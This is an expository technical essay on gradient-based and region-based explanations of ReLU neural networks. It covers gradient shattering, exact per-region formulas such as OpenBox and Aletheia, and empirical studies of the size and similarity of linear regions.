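The neurons still switch, and the input space still has many activation regions. But the two neurons in each pair always switch together, one turning on as the other turns off, and their jumps cancel, as in Armenta's two-neuron function. Every region therefore has the same formula until training makes the mirrored weights diverge.

The test used narrow convolutional networks of up to 198 layers, with ten models trained on CIFAR-10 for each result. The accuracy of plain ReLU networks fell steadily with depth, and at 198 layers it was below the 40 percent of a linear classifier. Networks with paired ReLUs and ordinary random weights also got worse. With the "looks linear" weights, the plain networks performed about as well as residual networks.

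This is good evidence that the starting weights were the obstacle, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of shattering. Only the "looks linear" networks began with orthogonal weight matrices, which are known to help very deep linear networks train. The result also isn't evidence about the gradients of the trained networks, which beat the linear classifier, so they must have stopped being linear.

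### A typical pair is not a pair of neighbors

The 1/2ᴸ result applies to typical pairs of inputs, which are many activation regions apart, so it doesn't show that the explanation becomes unrelated as soon as an input crosses one region boundary. For a typical pair in a network with 24 layers of 200 neurons, 50 neurons in each layer are on only for the first input and another 50 only for the second, so the activation patterns differ in 2,400 places. Since crossing a boundary typically switches one neuron, a path from one input to the other has to cross at least 2,400 boundaries.

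The route count also applies to neighboring regions, which differ only in whether one neuron is on. If 100 neurons are on in every layer and one more switches on, it adds 1 percent more routes. The gradient jump therefore has about a tenth of the gradient's typical size, and the correlation across the boundary is 1/√1.01, or 0.995, at any depth, the same as in the network with one hidden layer. Depth does change how many neurons switch over a given distance. By this count, the slopes at adjacent points on the grid of 256 inputs could be uncorrelated at depth 24 only if hundreds of boundaries lay between them.

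These correlations also give a rough estimate of how often a feature would switch from raising the output to lowering it. If the two slopes for a feature follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, their signs differ with probability arccos(r)/π. This probability is 3 percent across a single boundary, 25 percent at the correlation of 0.71 predicted for the 100-layer residual network with β = 0.1, and 50 percent for a typical pair in a deep plain network. By this measure, a random network seldom reverses an explanation at a single boundary, but it may do so over a change in the input too small to notice.

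The averages in the theorem are over random draws of the weights. A correlation of zero means that, across many such networks, the slope at one input does not help predict the slope at the other. The two slopes can still be close in a particular network, and the theorem does not bound the largest jump. It also does not cover weights or inputs chosen deliberately, as in the construction of g.

### Whether shattering survives training

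Balduzzi and colleagues state that their analysis applies at initialization and that shattering should decrease during training. Later authors often omit these qualifications. Sarpong and Commey call white-noise-like gradients a known property of deep networks, and *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) describes gradients in deep networks as becoming noisy and uncorrelated, without limiting the claim to untrained networks.

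Shattering is a lack of agreement between the saliency maps of different inputs. A single noisy-looking map can encourage the same conclusion, but it is evidence only of variation within that map. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) measures this variation by how sharply the scores change from pixel to pixel. A linear classifier with random weights would produce an extremely noisy map, but the map would be identical for every picture.

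Recent measurements on trained networks are suggestive at best, because they compare other kinds of gradients. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports on 16-layer networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Without skip connections, the similarity between the training signals at adjacent layers was only 0.05 to 0.07 by the end of training, no better than chance. Skip connections evidently still matter after training, but the similarity was measured between layers, not inputs. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares inputs, using gradients with respect to the weights. During training, these gradients became more alike for inputs with the same label and less alike for inputs with different labels.

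That mixed result is a reason to doubt that training simply reverses shattering. Another is Fort and colleagues' finding, summarized in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025), that the distance over which the loss gradients of two inputs tend to agree shrinks during training. However, *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) found that a measure of boundary density around the data can drop late in training, which would leave fewer jumps between nearby inputs. None of these studies repeats the grid experiment on a trained network.

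There is also a selection effect. In the CIFAR-10 test, the very deep networks that had shattered gradients at initialization learned little. People want explanations of networks that did learn, and most of the very deep ones have skip connections. The 24-layer plain network, whose slopes resemble white noise, therefore represents them poorly.

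## Two attempts to explain a network exactly, region by region

Two groups have broken trained ReLU networks into their linear formulas and offered the list of formulas as an explanation of the network. Chu and colleagues did this in 2018 with a method called OpenBox and presented their explanations as exact and consistent. Sudjianto and colleagues did it in 2020 with a software toolkit called Aletheia, but found so many unreliable formulas that they merged and replaced them.

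### What OpenBox produces

OpenBox runs every training example through the network and records its activation pattern. For each new pattern, it computes the linear formula for the corresponding region and lists it with the inequalities that bound the region. The list therefore starts with only the regions that contain training examples, and OpenBox adds a new region whenever a later input lands in one.

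Each prediction then has two explanations. The weights in the formula show which features raise or lower the score of each class, and the weights in the inequalities show why this formula applies to the input. OpenBox removes the many inequalities that are redundant because their boundaries never touch the region.

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. They trained one network to tell ankle boots from bags and another to tell coats from pullovers, with 8,000 images each. They compared OpenBox with LIME, which explains a prediction by randomly altering the input many times and fitting a linear model to the network's responses. On 600 test images from each pair of classes, OpenBox reproduced the network's probabilities exactly. LIME's predictions were far off for the coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

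### What the nearest-neighbor test measured

To test consistency, Chu and colleagues paired each image with its nearest neighbor and computed the cosine similarity between the two explanations. The similarity is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was 1 for about half the images with OpenBox, and clearly lower with LIME.

Two images in the same region have the same weights by construction, so the result mainly shows how often neighbors shared a region. That depends on the number of regions, and these networks were tiny. The paper's table lists eight neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second, though the text mentions an eleventh neuron in a first hidden layer, so the networks may have been somewhat larger. Ten neurons allow 1,024 patterns, of which the method found 78 for the boots and bags and 23 for the coats and pullovers.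 With so few regions, a high score is easy to get. If one region held 70 percent of the images, two images picked at random would both fall in it about half the time. A purely linear model has only one region, so it would score 1 on every pair.

For the other half of the images, the method guarantees nothing about how similar the two explanations are. Chu and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their interpretations consistent "per convex polytope". The test also provides little evidence about imperceptible changes, because each image's nearest neighbor in the dataset shows a different garment. In a network this small, an imperceptible change would rarely cross a region boundary, but larger networks can have far smaller regions.

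Chu and colleagues also trained both networks with a constraint that kept the weights non-negative and mostly zero, which made the maps of weights much easier to read. On the coats and pullovers, the constraint lowered test accuracy from 86.8 to 86.7 percent. It also reduced the number of patterns from 78 to 3 for the boots and bags and from 23 to 18 for the coats and pullovers. In each network, a single region then held most of the 8,000 images: 7,988 for the boots and bags and 7,874 for the coats and pullovers.

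Chu and colleagues interpret this as a "divide and conquer" strategy, in which the network handles a few difficult images separately so that one linear classifier can classify the rest. But 126 images are too few to explain the result. The large region's formula classified 89.4 percent of its own images correctly. Even if it misclassified all 126 others, its accuracy on the full training set would be 88 percent, whereas the paper's ordinary logistic regression reached only 84.7 percent. The network had evidently found a good linear classifier for nearly all the images, and its explanations agreed because, as in a linear model, the same formula applied to each of them.

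Chu and colleagues also used the constrained networks to test whether the weights identify the pixels that matter. They set the most heavily weighted pixels of an image to zero and measured how much the network's probability changed. On average, it changed more with the pixels chosen by OpenBox than with those chosen by LIME. This favors exact formulas, but the evidence comes from networks where a single region covers almost all the data, so an image can probably have several pixels set to zero and still lie where its formula applies.

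### A formula for almost every applicant

Sudjianto and colleagues, some of them at the bank Wells Fargo, wanted formulas because a regulated bank has to show that its models make sense, for example that a lower credit score raises the predicted risk of default. Aletheia extracts the formulas as OpenBox does, from the regions that contain training data, and then checks them.

The first check is the size of each region, measured by the number of training cases it contains. The table gives the results for four of the paper's benchmarks and its home loan study.

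| Data | Training cases | Hidden neurons | Regions found | Regions with one case or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with one feature | 1,600 | 160 | 64 | not given |
| Two concentric circles | 1,600 | 160 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | about 400 | 40 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit data | about 7,900 | 160 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home loans | 6,568 | 10 | 62 | 23% |

The FICO data, which the credit-scoring company released for a 2018 competition on explainable models, are the extreme case. The network has almost as many regions as training cases, so at least 6,900 regions must contain exactly one training case. A bank that explained this network region by region would in effect have a separate formula for nearly every applicant.

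The number of regions depends on the network as well as the data. On the home loans, Sudjianto and colleagues used two hidden layers of five neurons and found 62 patterns. Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, trained a network with three layers of ten neurons on the same dataset and found 202.

### Why one case is not enough

A formula for the FICO data has 36 numbers: a slope for each of the 35 features and a constant. A single case provides only one equation for these numbers, so infinitely many other formulas would give that case the same score. Most of them would rank the features differently, and some would reverse the signs of the slopes.

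All the formulas come from the same weights, which training adjusted to the whole dataset, so a region's formula also depends on cases in other regions. But when the region contains only one case, there is no second case to check a slope against. If the formula gives income a positive effect on repayment, nobody can check this by comparing applicants in the region with different incomes. The formula is still exactly what the network computes there, but it is poor evidence of how income affects repayment.

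A region can contain many cases and still have this problem if they all belong to one class. If every borrower in a region repaid, there is no difference in outcome to explain, so any formula that gives them all a low risk fits equally well. Knauth points out that the line where such a formula switches classes may not pass through the region.

Larger regions are not necessarily safe either. The largest region for the Boston house prices contains only 20 cases, and its formula has 14 coefficients. But a small region is harmless if its neighbors have almost the same formula. In Yarotsky's approximation of x², for example, a thousand narrow pieces follow one smooth curve. Aletheia therefore also checks how similar the formulas are and how well each one works outside its own region.

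### Similar formulas and formulas that travel

To show how similar the formulas are, Aletheia compresses each formula's coefficients to two dimensions and plots their direction. For the house prices, the formulas of several larger regions point the same way, which suggests that they are near-duplicates. For the two circles, the directions spread over the full 360 degrees, as they should in a correct set of formulas, because the boundary between the inner and outer circles faces a different way at every point.

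The extrapolation check applies one region's formula to the entire training set. For classifiers, Sudjianto and colleagues measure performance by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the circles example, the formulas from the two largest regions have AUCs of 0.74 and 0.92 within their own regions, but both drop to 0.50 over all the data, because a linear formula that separates the circles on one side ranks the classes in reverse on the opposite side. For the house prices, the formula from the largest region has a squared error about 15 times as large outside that region as inside it.

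The credit data show the reverse pattern. Many of the FICO formulas ranked all the applicants better than they ranked the few in their own region, and Sudjianto and colleagues found that these formulas had similar coefficients. In the home-loan network, the formula from the largest region has an AUC of 0.79 on its own 2,303 loans and 0.834 on the full training set. The whole network, with all 62 formulas, reaches 0.848, so this one formula ranks borrowers nearly as well as all of them together.

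Two formulas with similar AUCs can still weight features differently. If two features rise and fall together, one formula can put most of the weight on the first and another on the second. The two formulas will rank most borrowers in the same order but give very different explanations.

### Merging the regions

Aletheia deals with the unreliable formulas by combining regions. It represents each region by the average of its training cases and links it to the regions whose averages are nearest. Each region starts as its own group, and Aletheia repeatedly joins linked groups with similar slopes and constants until a chosen number remain, typically no more than 20. Any group with too few cases, for instance fewer than 30, joins its nearest large group. Finally, Aletheia discards the old formulas and fits a new linear or logistic regression to the cases in each group.

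The table compares the original networks with the merged models on test data. The first four rows are averages over 100 repetitions. Lower squared error and higher AUC are better.

| Data | Measure | Network | Merged model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with one feature | Squared error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
| Two concentric circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | Squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
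| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |
| Home loans | AUC | 0.832 | 0.839 | 3 |

Merging reduces accuracy most on the wave and the circles, where the true relationship bends sharply. It doesn't reduce accuracy on the FICO data. In the example that Sudjianto and colleagues plot, all the regions merge into a single group, and they conclude that logistic regression is enough for this dataset. The improvement on the home loans is less certain, because it comes from one network and the paper's text gives that network's test AUC as 0.843 instead of 0.832. If 0.843 is correct, merging made the model slightly worse.

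The merged home-loan model is easier to explain. Its largest group holds about 85 percent of the loans, and there the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value matter most. In a second group, in which 90 percent of borrowers defaulted, the most important feature is whether the borrower is already behind on payments. In the third, which is mostly borrowers with good credit, it is whether the loan dates from before or after the financial crisis. The formula for this third group was fitted to 219 loans with 55 features each, and only about 32 of those loans defaulted. Its AUC of 0.987 on the same loans may be due in large part to overfitting, although the regression penalizes large coefficients.

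The explanations are stable because there are only three formulas, so most small changes to a loan don't change its explanation. But the new formulas no longer describe the network exactly. Aletheia fits them to the borrowers' actual outcomes and uses the network only to divide the borrowers into groups, so they aren't approximations to the network in the usual sense either. Sudjianto and colleagues still describe the result as exact and consistent. This is correct if the bank uses the merged model in place of the network, but not if it uses the merged model to explain the network.

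After merging, neighboring formulas also stop matching on their shared boundary, because each group's regression is fitted separately. Two nearly identical borrowers on either side of a group's border can therefore receive different scores as well as different explanations. The bank also has to keep the original network, because its activation patterns are used to look up the right group.

Sudjianto and colleagues offer a second simplification that avoids both problems. They build a new network with a single hidden layer and one neuron for each merged group, start each neuron from its group's formula, and train the network a little further. For the home loans, the new network has three neurons and a test AUC of 0.837. It is continuous and does not need the old network. As a ReLU network, it still has gradient jumps, but three neurons can create at most eight regions.

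Knauth's method removes neurons from such a single-layer network one at a time. A neuron with a small output weight causes only a small gradient jump, other things being equal, so merging the regions on its two sides changes the network little. On the home loans, the flattened network began with 201 neurons and was most accurate with 17. Knauth warns against removing many neurons at once, because many small bends in the same direction may add up to a broad curve. The same caution applies to merging regions by similarity, since in Yarotsky's approximation the formulas of neighboring regions are always similar but those at the two ends are different.

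### Are contradictory formulas simply true?

A defender of exact explanations can reply that differences between regions are not a defect, because the slope of a nonlinear function changes and an explanation that omitted this would be wrong. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) take a similar position in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*. They extract rules for the behavior of autonomous systems directly from a network's regions and argue that these rules reflect the network accurately because they come from its geometry.

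The reply is clearly right for the two circles, since no single linear formula could separate them. In the home loan data, one feature is the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicts. A longer horizon lowers the predicted risk in the group with poor credit and raises it in the group with good credit. A single averaged slope would hide both effects. Sudjianto and colleagues regard the reversal as correct, because a weak borrower who has gone a long time without defaulting has become a better risk, while a strong borrower has had more time to run into trouble.

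But this reversal comes from the merged model, where each formula is based on hundreds of loans or more. The reply is much weaker for the 7,423 formulas of the FICO network. A single logistic regression, or occasionally a few, predicted new cases slightly better than the network did, so the differences between those thousands of formulas did not help to predict who would repay. They accurately describe how the network behaves, but they aren't evidence of anything nonlinear about credit.

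Comparing accuracy before and after merging is therefore a useful test of the reply. For the circles, accuracy falls when the formulas merge, so at least some of the disagreement between them carried information about the data. Accuracy does not fall for the FICO data, but an applicant may still care about the disagreement, because if the bank uses the original network, the applicant's score depends on that network's formula, however arbitrary.

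Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, object that even one region's formula can be contradictory. In their example, two first-layer neurons feed one second-layer neuron, and the output is −2x₁ + 5 in the region where all three are on. The route through the first neuron contributes slopes of −1 for x₁ and +1 for x₂, and the route through the second contributes −1 for each. The x₂ slopes cancel, so x₂ doesn't appear in the formula. Lim and colleagues consider this contradictory because one route supports the predicted class and the other opposes it. They would report only the supporting route, which gives x₂ a positive score.

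That score is misleading for anyone who wants to change the output. At the point (1, 4) the output is 3, and raising x₂ to 4.5 leaves it at 3. The region's formula correctly shows that x₂ has no effect there. The route instead shows which parts of the input drive the neurons that favor the prediction.

Leaving out routes can still help with larger changes to the input. Lim and colleagues restored the pixels of a picture in order of importance and tracked an image classifier's performance. Their method scored 0.936, compared with 0.822 for the plain gradient and 0.883 for gradient × input, the two standard ways to read the exact formula. When they deleted pixels instead, a test in which lower scores are better, their method scored 0.179, compared with 0.255 for the gradient and 0.215 for gradient × input. Both tests change so much of the picture that the input must leave its original region,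 so that region's formula can be expected to do poorly.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) explains a ReLU network by adding up contributions from all the regions, each with a weight that the analyst chooses. The formula for each region stays exact, but the explanation depends on which regions the analyst thinks are relevant.

### Recent claims of stability

Some newer region-based methods are also presented as giving stable explanations, though in different senses of "stable". Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute the exact formula for each input and say that this avoids the usual randomness of explanation methods. LIME can give two different answers for the same input because it samples at random, while an exact formula always gives the same answer. OpenBox already had this repeatability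 at a single input, and it doesn't make the formula at a nearby input any more similar.

Cheng, Na and Li (2026) accept that the exact regions are too small and numerous to explain anything, so *REALM* groups them, as Aletheia does. The method first trains a second network, with a single wide hidden layer, to imitate the original. It then sorts that network's activation patterns into a chosen number of groups and fits a linear model to each. The prediction is a weighted average of these models' outputs, usually with most of the weight on one model.

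In their results on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, the original network's typical error was 89 bicycles and the imitation's was 90. Grouping raised the error to 142, still much better than the 203 of a single linear model. Nearly all the added error came from replacing many exact formulas with a few approximate ones. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work that found many regions of trained networks to be redundant, with formulas much like those nearby, but the bicycle data suggest that one cannot always merge regions without losing much accuracy.

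Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model with known groups and straight borders, an input stays in its group under any disturbance smaller than a certain margin. If the disturbance is random, the margin their guarantee requires grows with the number of groups K as √(2 log(K − 1)), so going from 10 groups to 150 raises it by about half. Adding groups would usually also bring the borders closer to the data, but the result does not account for this. It covers only the chance of switching groups, not how much the explanation changes when a switch occurs.

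Their main experiments measure stability differently again, by how little accuracy varied over five training runs. A method could be stable by this measure and still reverse its explanation between neighboring inputs. In the basic version of REALM, the mixing weights depend only on which neurons are on, so the prediction can jump whenever a neuron switches. A variant instead computes the weights from the features with a logistic regression. For tabular data, the weights and the resulting blend of linear formulas change continuously with the input, so the sudden jumps disappear. Across six datasets, the variant's performance was at most 1.6 percent worse than the basic version's. However, its formulas do not exactly match the original network in any region.

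## Measurements on trained networks: how small the regions are and how alike neighbors are

How much the instability matters in practice depends on how far an input can move before its formula changes and how much the formula then changes. Lee and colleagues measured that distance in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits and found that it was typically shorter than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

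### The distance to the nearest boundary

The region margin is the distance from an input to the nearest boundary of its activation region. It equals the smallest value of |z|/‖∇z‖ over all hidden neurons, where z is the weighted sum entering a neuron and ∇z is the gradient of that sum with respect to the input. Within the region, a step s changes the sum to z + ∇z·s, and the neuron switches when this reaches zero. The shortest step that makes it zero runs along or against the gradient and has length |z|/‖∇z‖.

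The boundaries of deeper neurons bend, so for some neurons this ratio is not the true distance to the boundary. The smallest ratio is still the true distance to the nearest boundary. In a ball around the input whose radius is smaller than every ratio, no first-layer neuron can reach zero. The second-layer sums therefore stay affine throughout the ball and cannot reach zero either, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The ratio doesn't depend on how a neuron is scaled, because doubling its incoming weights and bias doubles both z and ∇z.

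The calculation requires the gradient of every hidden neuron, not just of the output. Lee and colleagues compute these gradients without any backward passes. They freeze each neuron in its current state, which makes the network affine. They then feed it an input of all zeros and an input with a 1 for one pixel and zeros elsewhere. The difference between a neuron's values on the two inputs is its slope for that pixel. A 28 × 28 image takes 785 inputs, which can run in parallel.

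### Ten thousand digits in ten thousand regions

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images. The network had four hidden layers of 300 neurons and classified 98 percent of the test images correctly. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in its own region, and no two had the same slopes. In OpenBox's nearest-neighbor test, about half the images had exactly the same slopes as their neighbor, but the same test on this network would yield no such pairs.

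The median margin was 0.0006, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Image files usually store 256 gray levels, so the smallest change they can record is one level in one pixel, which has length 1/255, or about 0.0039. This is more than six times the median margin. For at least three quarters of the test images, the ball in which the formula is guaranteed to hold contains no other image that such a file could store.

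The margin, however, is a worst case over all directions, and most directions allow larger changes. Lee and colleagues also measured the margin by adding up the brightness changes of all the pixels. This margin depends on the single most sensitive pixel and had a median of 0.0053. For a typical image, changing any one pixel by one gray level therefore leaves the formula unchanged, but for at least one pixel, a change of two levels replaces it (ignoring that a black pixel cannot get darker).

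### Training for larger regions

Lee and colleagues then tried to enlarge the regions during training. Rewarding the margin directly works poorly, because it depends only on the nearest neuron and contains a division that makes it hard to optimize. They used the freedom to rescale neurons instead. If |z| is at least 1 for every neuron at every training input, each boundary is at least 1/‖∇z‖ away by the formula, so shorter gradients mean larger margins. Their method, ROLL (for "robust local linearity"), adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each neuron and training input, the penalty is

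‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|),

and the method averages it over the neurons. The first term shortens the neuron's gradient. The second pushes its sum away from zero, on whichever side the sum already lies, and C sets the balance between the two. A support vector machine, an older type of linear classifier, uses nearly the same expression to keep its boundary far from the training points. ROLL applies it to every hidden neuron and ignores the labels.

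| Training | Accuracy | Regions among 10,000 test images | Median margin | Margins of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 to 0.0013 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.0037 to 0.0182 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.0125 to 0.0604 |

With ROLL training, the median margin was 15 times as large as in the ordinary network at equal accuracy, and 50 times as large when accuracy was one percentage point lower. A typical image in the first ROLL network had about the same margin as the largest among all 10,000 images in the ordinary network. These distances are still short, because changing every pixel by one gray level, which nobody would notice, moves an image by 28 × 0.0039, or 0.11, nearly four times the largest median in the table.

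As the regions grew, some came to contain several test images. In the network that kept its accuracy, images in the same region always had the same label. In the less accurate network, some regions contained different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7, so the same linear formula scored both.

With the full penalty, each training step took about 20 times as long as without it. Estimating the gradient lengths from three randomly chosen pixels reduced this to a little over twice as long, with similar accuracy and margins. In a recurrent network that identified speakers from recordings of a Japanese vowel, the margins grew about 4-fold at equal accuracy and 20-fold when accuracy fell by one point. However, Lee and colleagues tuned that network on its test data.

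The gain was much smaller on a realistic image classifier, an 18-layer residual network for the photographs of Caltech-256. With about 268,000 input values per photograph, computing margins was too expensive, so Lee and colleagues compared gradients directly. They altered each photograph at random 8,000 times, by up to 8/256 in each input value, and added up the absolute changes in the gradient. The median photograph had an average change of 777 with ordinary training and 732 with ROLL, a reduction of 6 percent. The most unstable photograph improved more, from 3,667 to 2,652, and accuracy stayed at about 81 percent. (They also searched for the most damaging alteration within the same limits, which is closer to an attack than to a measurement of typical behavior.)

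The gain may be small partly because Lee and colleagues could apply only a light penalty. The largest penalty weight that did not reduce accuracy was 0.001, compared with 2 for the digits, and the network had already learned most of its features from other photographs. They also measured the distance to the first boundary on the digits, but on the photographs they measured how much the gradient changes over a distance that probably crosses many boundaries. Moving the first boundary farther away need not reduce that change, because the remaining jumps can be larger. The figures of 777 and 732 also do not show how unstable the explanations were, since that depends on how long the gradients were to begin with. ROLL encourages shorter gradients, so part of the 6 percent drop could come from the gradients being shorter rather than more stable.

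### What the surrounding formulas look like

Zhang and Wu (2020) tested similarity more directly in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, comparing each image's formula with the formulas in the regions around it. Their networks also classified MNIST digits and had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each. Some used batch normalization, and others used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. All reached 97.5 to 98.3 percent accuracy.

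For each of 1,000 test images, Zhang and Wu picked 100 random directions, moved the image up to a distance of 0.2 along each, and recorded every new region it entered. In each region they took the gradient of the difference between the two highest class scores, which shows what favors the predicted digit over the second-highest-scoring one. They computed the cosine similarity between this gradient and the same gradient at the original image.

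The surrounding gradients were highly similar to the original, and slightly less so with batch normalization. Zhang and Wu plot the distributions of these similarities but don't report averages or percentiles. Results were similar in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, where dropout also lowered the similarity.

They covered a distance of 0.2 with pixels ranging from −1 to 1, which corresponds to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than 160 times the median region margin in Lee and colleagues' ordinary network, but it is visually small: spread over 784 pixels, it comes to less than one gray level per pixel. A path of that length can cross many region boundaries, so the comparison isn't limited to immediate neighbors.

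High similarity is expected in networks this wide. If half the neurons in each layer are active, a newly active neuron adds one route for every 512 that already pass through its layer. The route count for random weights then gives a correlation of 0.999 between the slopes on the two sides of a boundary. After 100 switches spread evenly over the three layers, the correlation would still be about 0.9. This is only a rough check, because trained weights are not random.

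Two explanations with a similarity of 0.9 can still differ on individual pixels. If the slopes followed a joint normal distribution, 14 percent of them would have opposite signs in the two explanations. Most of these slopes would be close to zero, so the pixels with the highest scores would usually keep their signs.

The result is also limited because Zhang and Wu used only directions that leave all ten class scores unchanged to first order, so the scores stay exactly constant until the path leaves the original region. With 784 pixels and ten scores, this excludes at most ten dimensions, and a random direction would have only about 1 percent of its squared length in them. But those dimensions matter most to someone who wants to know how to alter the prediction, because the scores change along them.

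Such a test could miss disagreement between neighbors. Suppose a network has many inputs but its output is the jagged function g, which depends only on the feature x. Any direction that leaves the output unchanged also leaves x unchanged, so moving in that direction would never cross a boundary where the slope reverses, and the test would find no disagreement. Trained networks probably don't behave like this, but Zhang and Wu's result doesn't rule it out. Testing 100 random directions could also miss a rare neighbor with a very different formula.

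Zhang and Wu's fully connected networks also had only three hidden layers. They cite the work on shattered gradients as a reason to expect less similarity in deeper networks.

### Why a tiny region can have agreeable neighbors

The measurements of Lee and colleagues and of Zhang and Wu are compatible, because the margin depends on where the region boundaries are, not on how much the linear function changes across them. The margin is the distance to the nearest boundary, so it shrinks when a network has more neurons, even if each neuron then has less effect.

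In a random network with one hidden layer of N neurons, the number of boundaries along a given stretch of input grows in proportion to N, while the size of each jump in the explanation falls in proportion to 1/√N. The jumps have random signs, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, which offsets the smaller size of each jump. With 100 times as many neurons, the regions are 100 times as narrow, but the explanation typically changes by the same amount over the stretch.

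For the same reason, margins cannot be used to distinguish the function g from Yarotsky's approximation of x², which has the same boundary points but far smaller jumps. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found a related mismatch in real networks. Along some input directions, the density of regions did not track how much the function varied, and learning correlated with the variation rather than the density.

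The size of a jump depends partly on which layer the switching neuron is in. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) argues that the largest gradient jumps come from neurons in the narrowest layer. The number of routes through each neuron may explain this. If a layer has 10 active neurons instead of 100, switching on one more adds 10 percent to the routes. The correlation across the boundary is then 0.95, and about 10 percent of the slopes change sign instead of 3 percent. An analyst who finds a boundary close to an input should therefore also check the width of the switching neuron's layer.

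The regions can be extremely long in some directions. Zhang and Wu searched each test image's region for the point that the network would most confidently assign to each of the ten digits. In their networks without batch normalization or dropout, the farthest of these points was on average about 24 or 26 away from the image, depending on the learning rate. The longest possible distance between two images on their scale is 56. A region can therefore extend more than 40 percent of that distance in one direction, while in another, judging by Lee and colleagues' margins, it may end within a fraction of a gray level. Batch normalization reduced the average to 15 or 8.

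The network often makes several different predictions within one of these long regions. In the ordinary network with the lower learning rate, a region contained points that the network would assign to 8.8 of the ten digits on average, although those points need not look like digits. A single linear formula could therefore separate nearly all the digits within one region, much as an ordinary linear classifier does. With the higher learning rate, the average was 1.1. Two inputs in the same region are thus not generally unlikely to receive different labels, though they may be if they are very close together. Hanin and Rolnick relied on this being unlikely when they suggested that the typical distance to a region boundary gives a rough lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the network misclassifies.

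### How many neurons, and how many neighbors

The number of neurons largely determines how close the nearest boundary is. Hanin and Rolnick proved that at initialization, the average distance is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons, however the neurons are divided into layers. They also trained networks of various shapes on MNIST and measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary, calculating it with the same ratio as Lee and colleagues. Throughout training, the average stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. Points drawn from the training or test images gave similar results.

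Lee and colleagues' network had 1,200 neurons, so this rule gives an average margin between 0.0003 and 0.0013, if the pixel scales match. Their median of 0.0006 falls within that range, so margins this small are ordinary for networks of this size. However, Hanin and Rolnick found that distances in one small network spanned many orders of magnitude, so an individual margin can be far from the average.

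Recent theory explains why the number of neurons matters so much more than depth. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, derive how densely each layer's switches lie along a line through the input space of a wide random network. With the usual weights, the density for a neuron in layer ℓ at position t is

√(2ℓ)·σ / (π(2t² + ℓσ²)),

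where σ is the standard deviation of the biases. Over the whole line this integrates to 1 for every ℓ. A neuron in the tenth layer therefore switches about once on average along a very long line, just like a neuron in the first. Depth affects where the switches lie, because the curve becomes wider and flatter in later layers, but not how many there are. Hanin and Rolnick had counted about one region per neuron along lines through untrained networks, which fits this formula.

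Each region has many neighbors besides the one across its nearest boundary. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for generic weights, each region has at least as many neighbors as there are input features or first-layer neurons, whichever is fewer. A region can't have more neighbors than the network has neurons, because each neighbor differs in the state of a different neuron. Every region in the network of Lee and colleagues therefore has between 300 and 1,200 neighbors, so the region containing each digit borders hundreds of others with alternative formulas.

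Gaines and Bi also prove that the average number of neighbors per region is at most twice the number of input features, no matter how wide or deep the network is. The FICO credit network has 35 features, so its regions have at most 70 neighbors on average. Finding which neurons supply a face takes more work than computing a margin because it requires solving an optimization problem for each neuron.

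Gaines and Bi trained networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 neurons on artificial clustering problems and found about five million regions per network. They estimated that one could get from any region to any other by crossing about 71 boundaries or fewer. If two distant regions have very different formulas, at least one crossing between them must therefore account for about 1/71 of the difference or more. So a large number of regions does not by itself make the change at each boundary negligible.

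They also found that regions containing training data tend to have more neighbors than other regions. This held for digits, photographs and California house prices, although for the two image datasets they examined a small hidden representation instead of the pixels. They cannot yet explain this.

### How training moves the boundaries

Training rearranges the boundaries more than it changes their number. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the average distance to the nearest boundary rose quickly and then fell back more slowly over 20 passes through the data. They speculate that a network first learns broad patterns, which need few regions, and then fits individual examples with smaller regions.

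The same pattern appears around individual data points. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, counted how many neurons could switch within a ball of fixed radius around an image. If C neurons can switch, the ball meets at most 2ᶜ regions, and if none can, one formula covers the whole ball. They trained small networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 4 in pictures reduced to 6 × 6 pixels. The bound fell during the first few passes through the data and then rose, and this trend was clearer around real digits than around random pictures.

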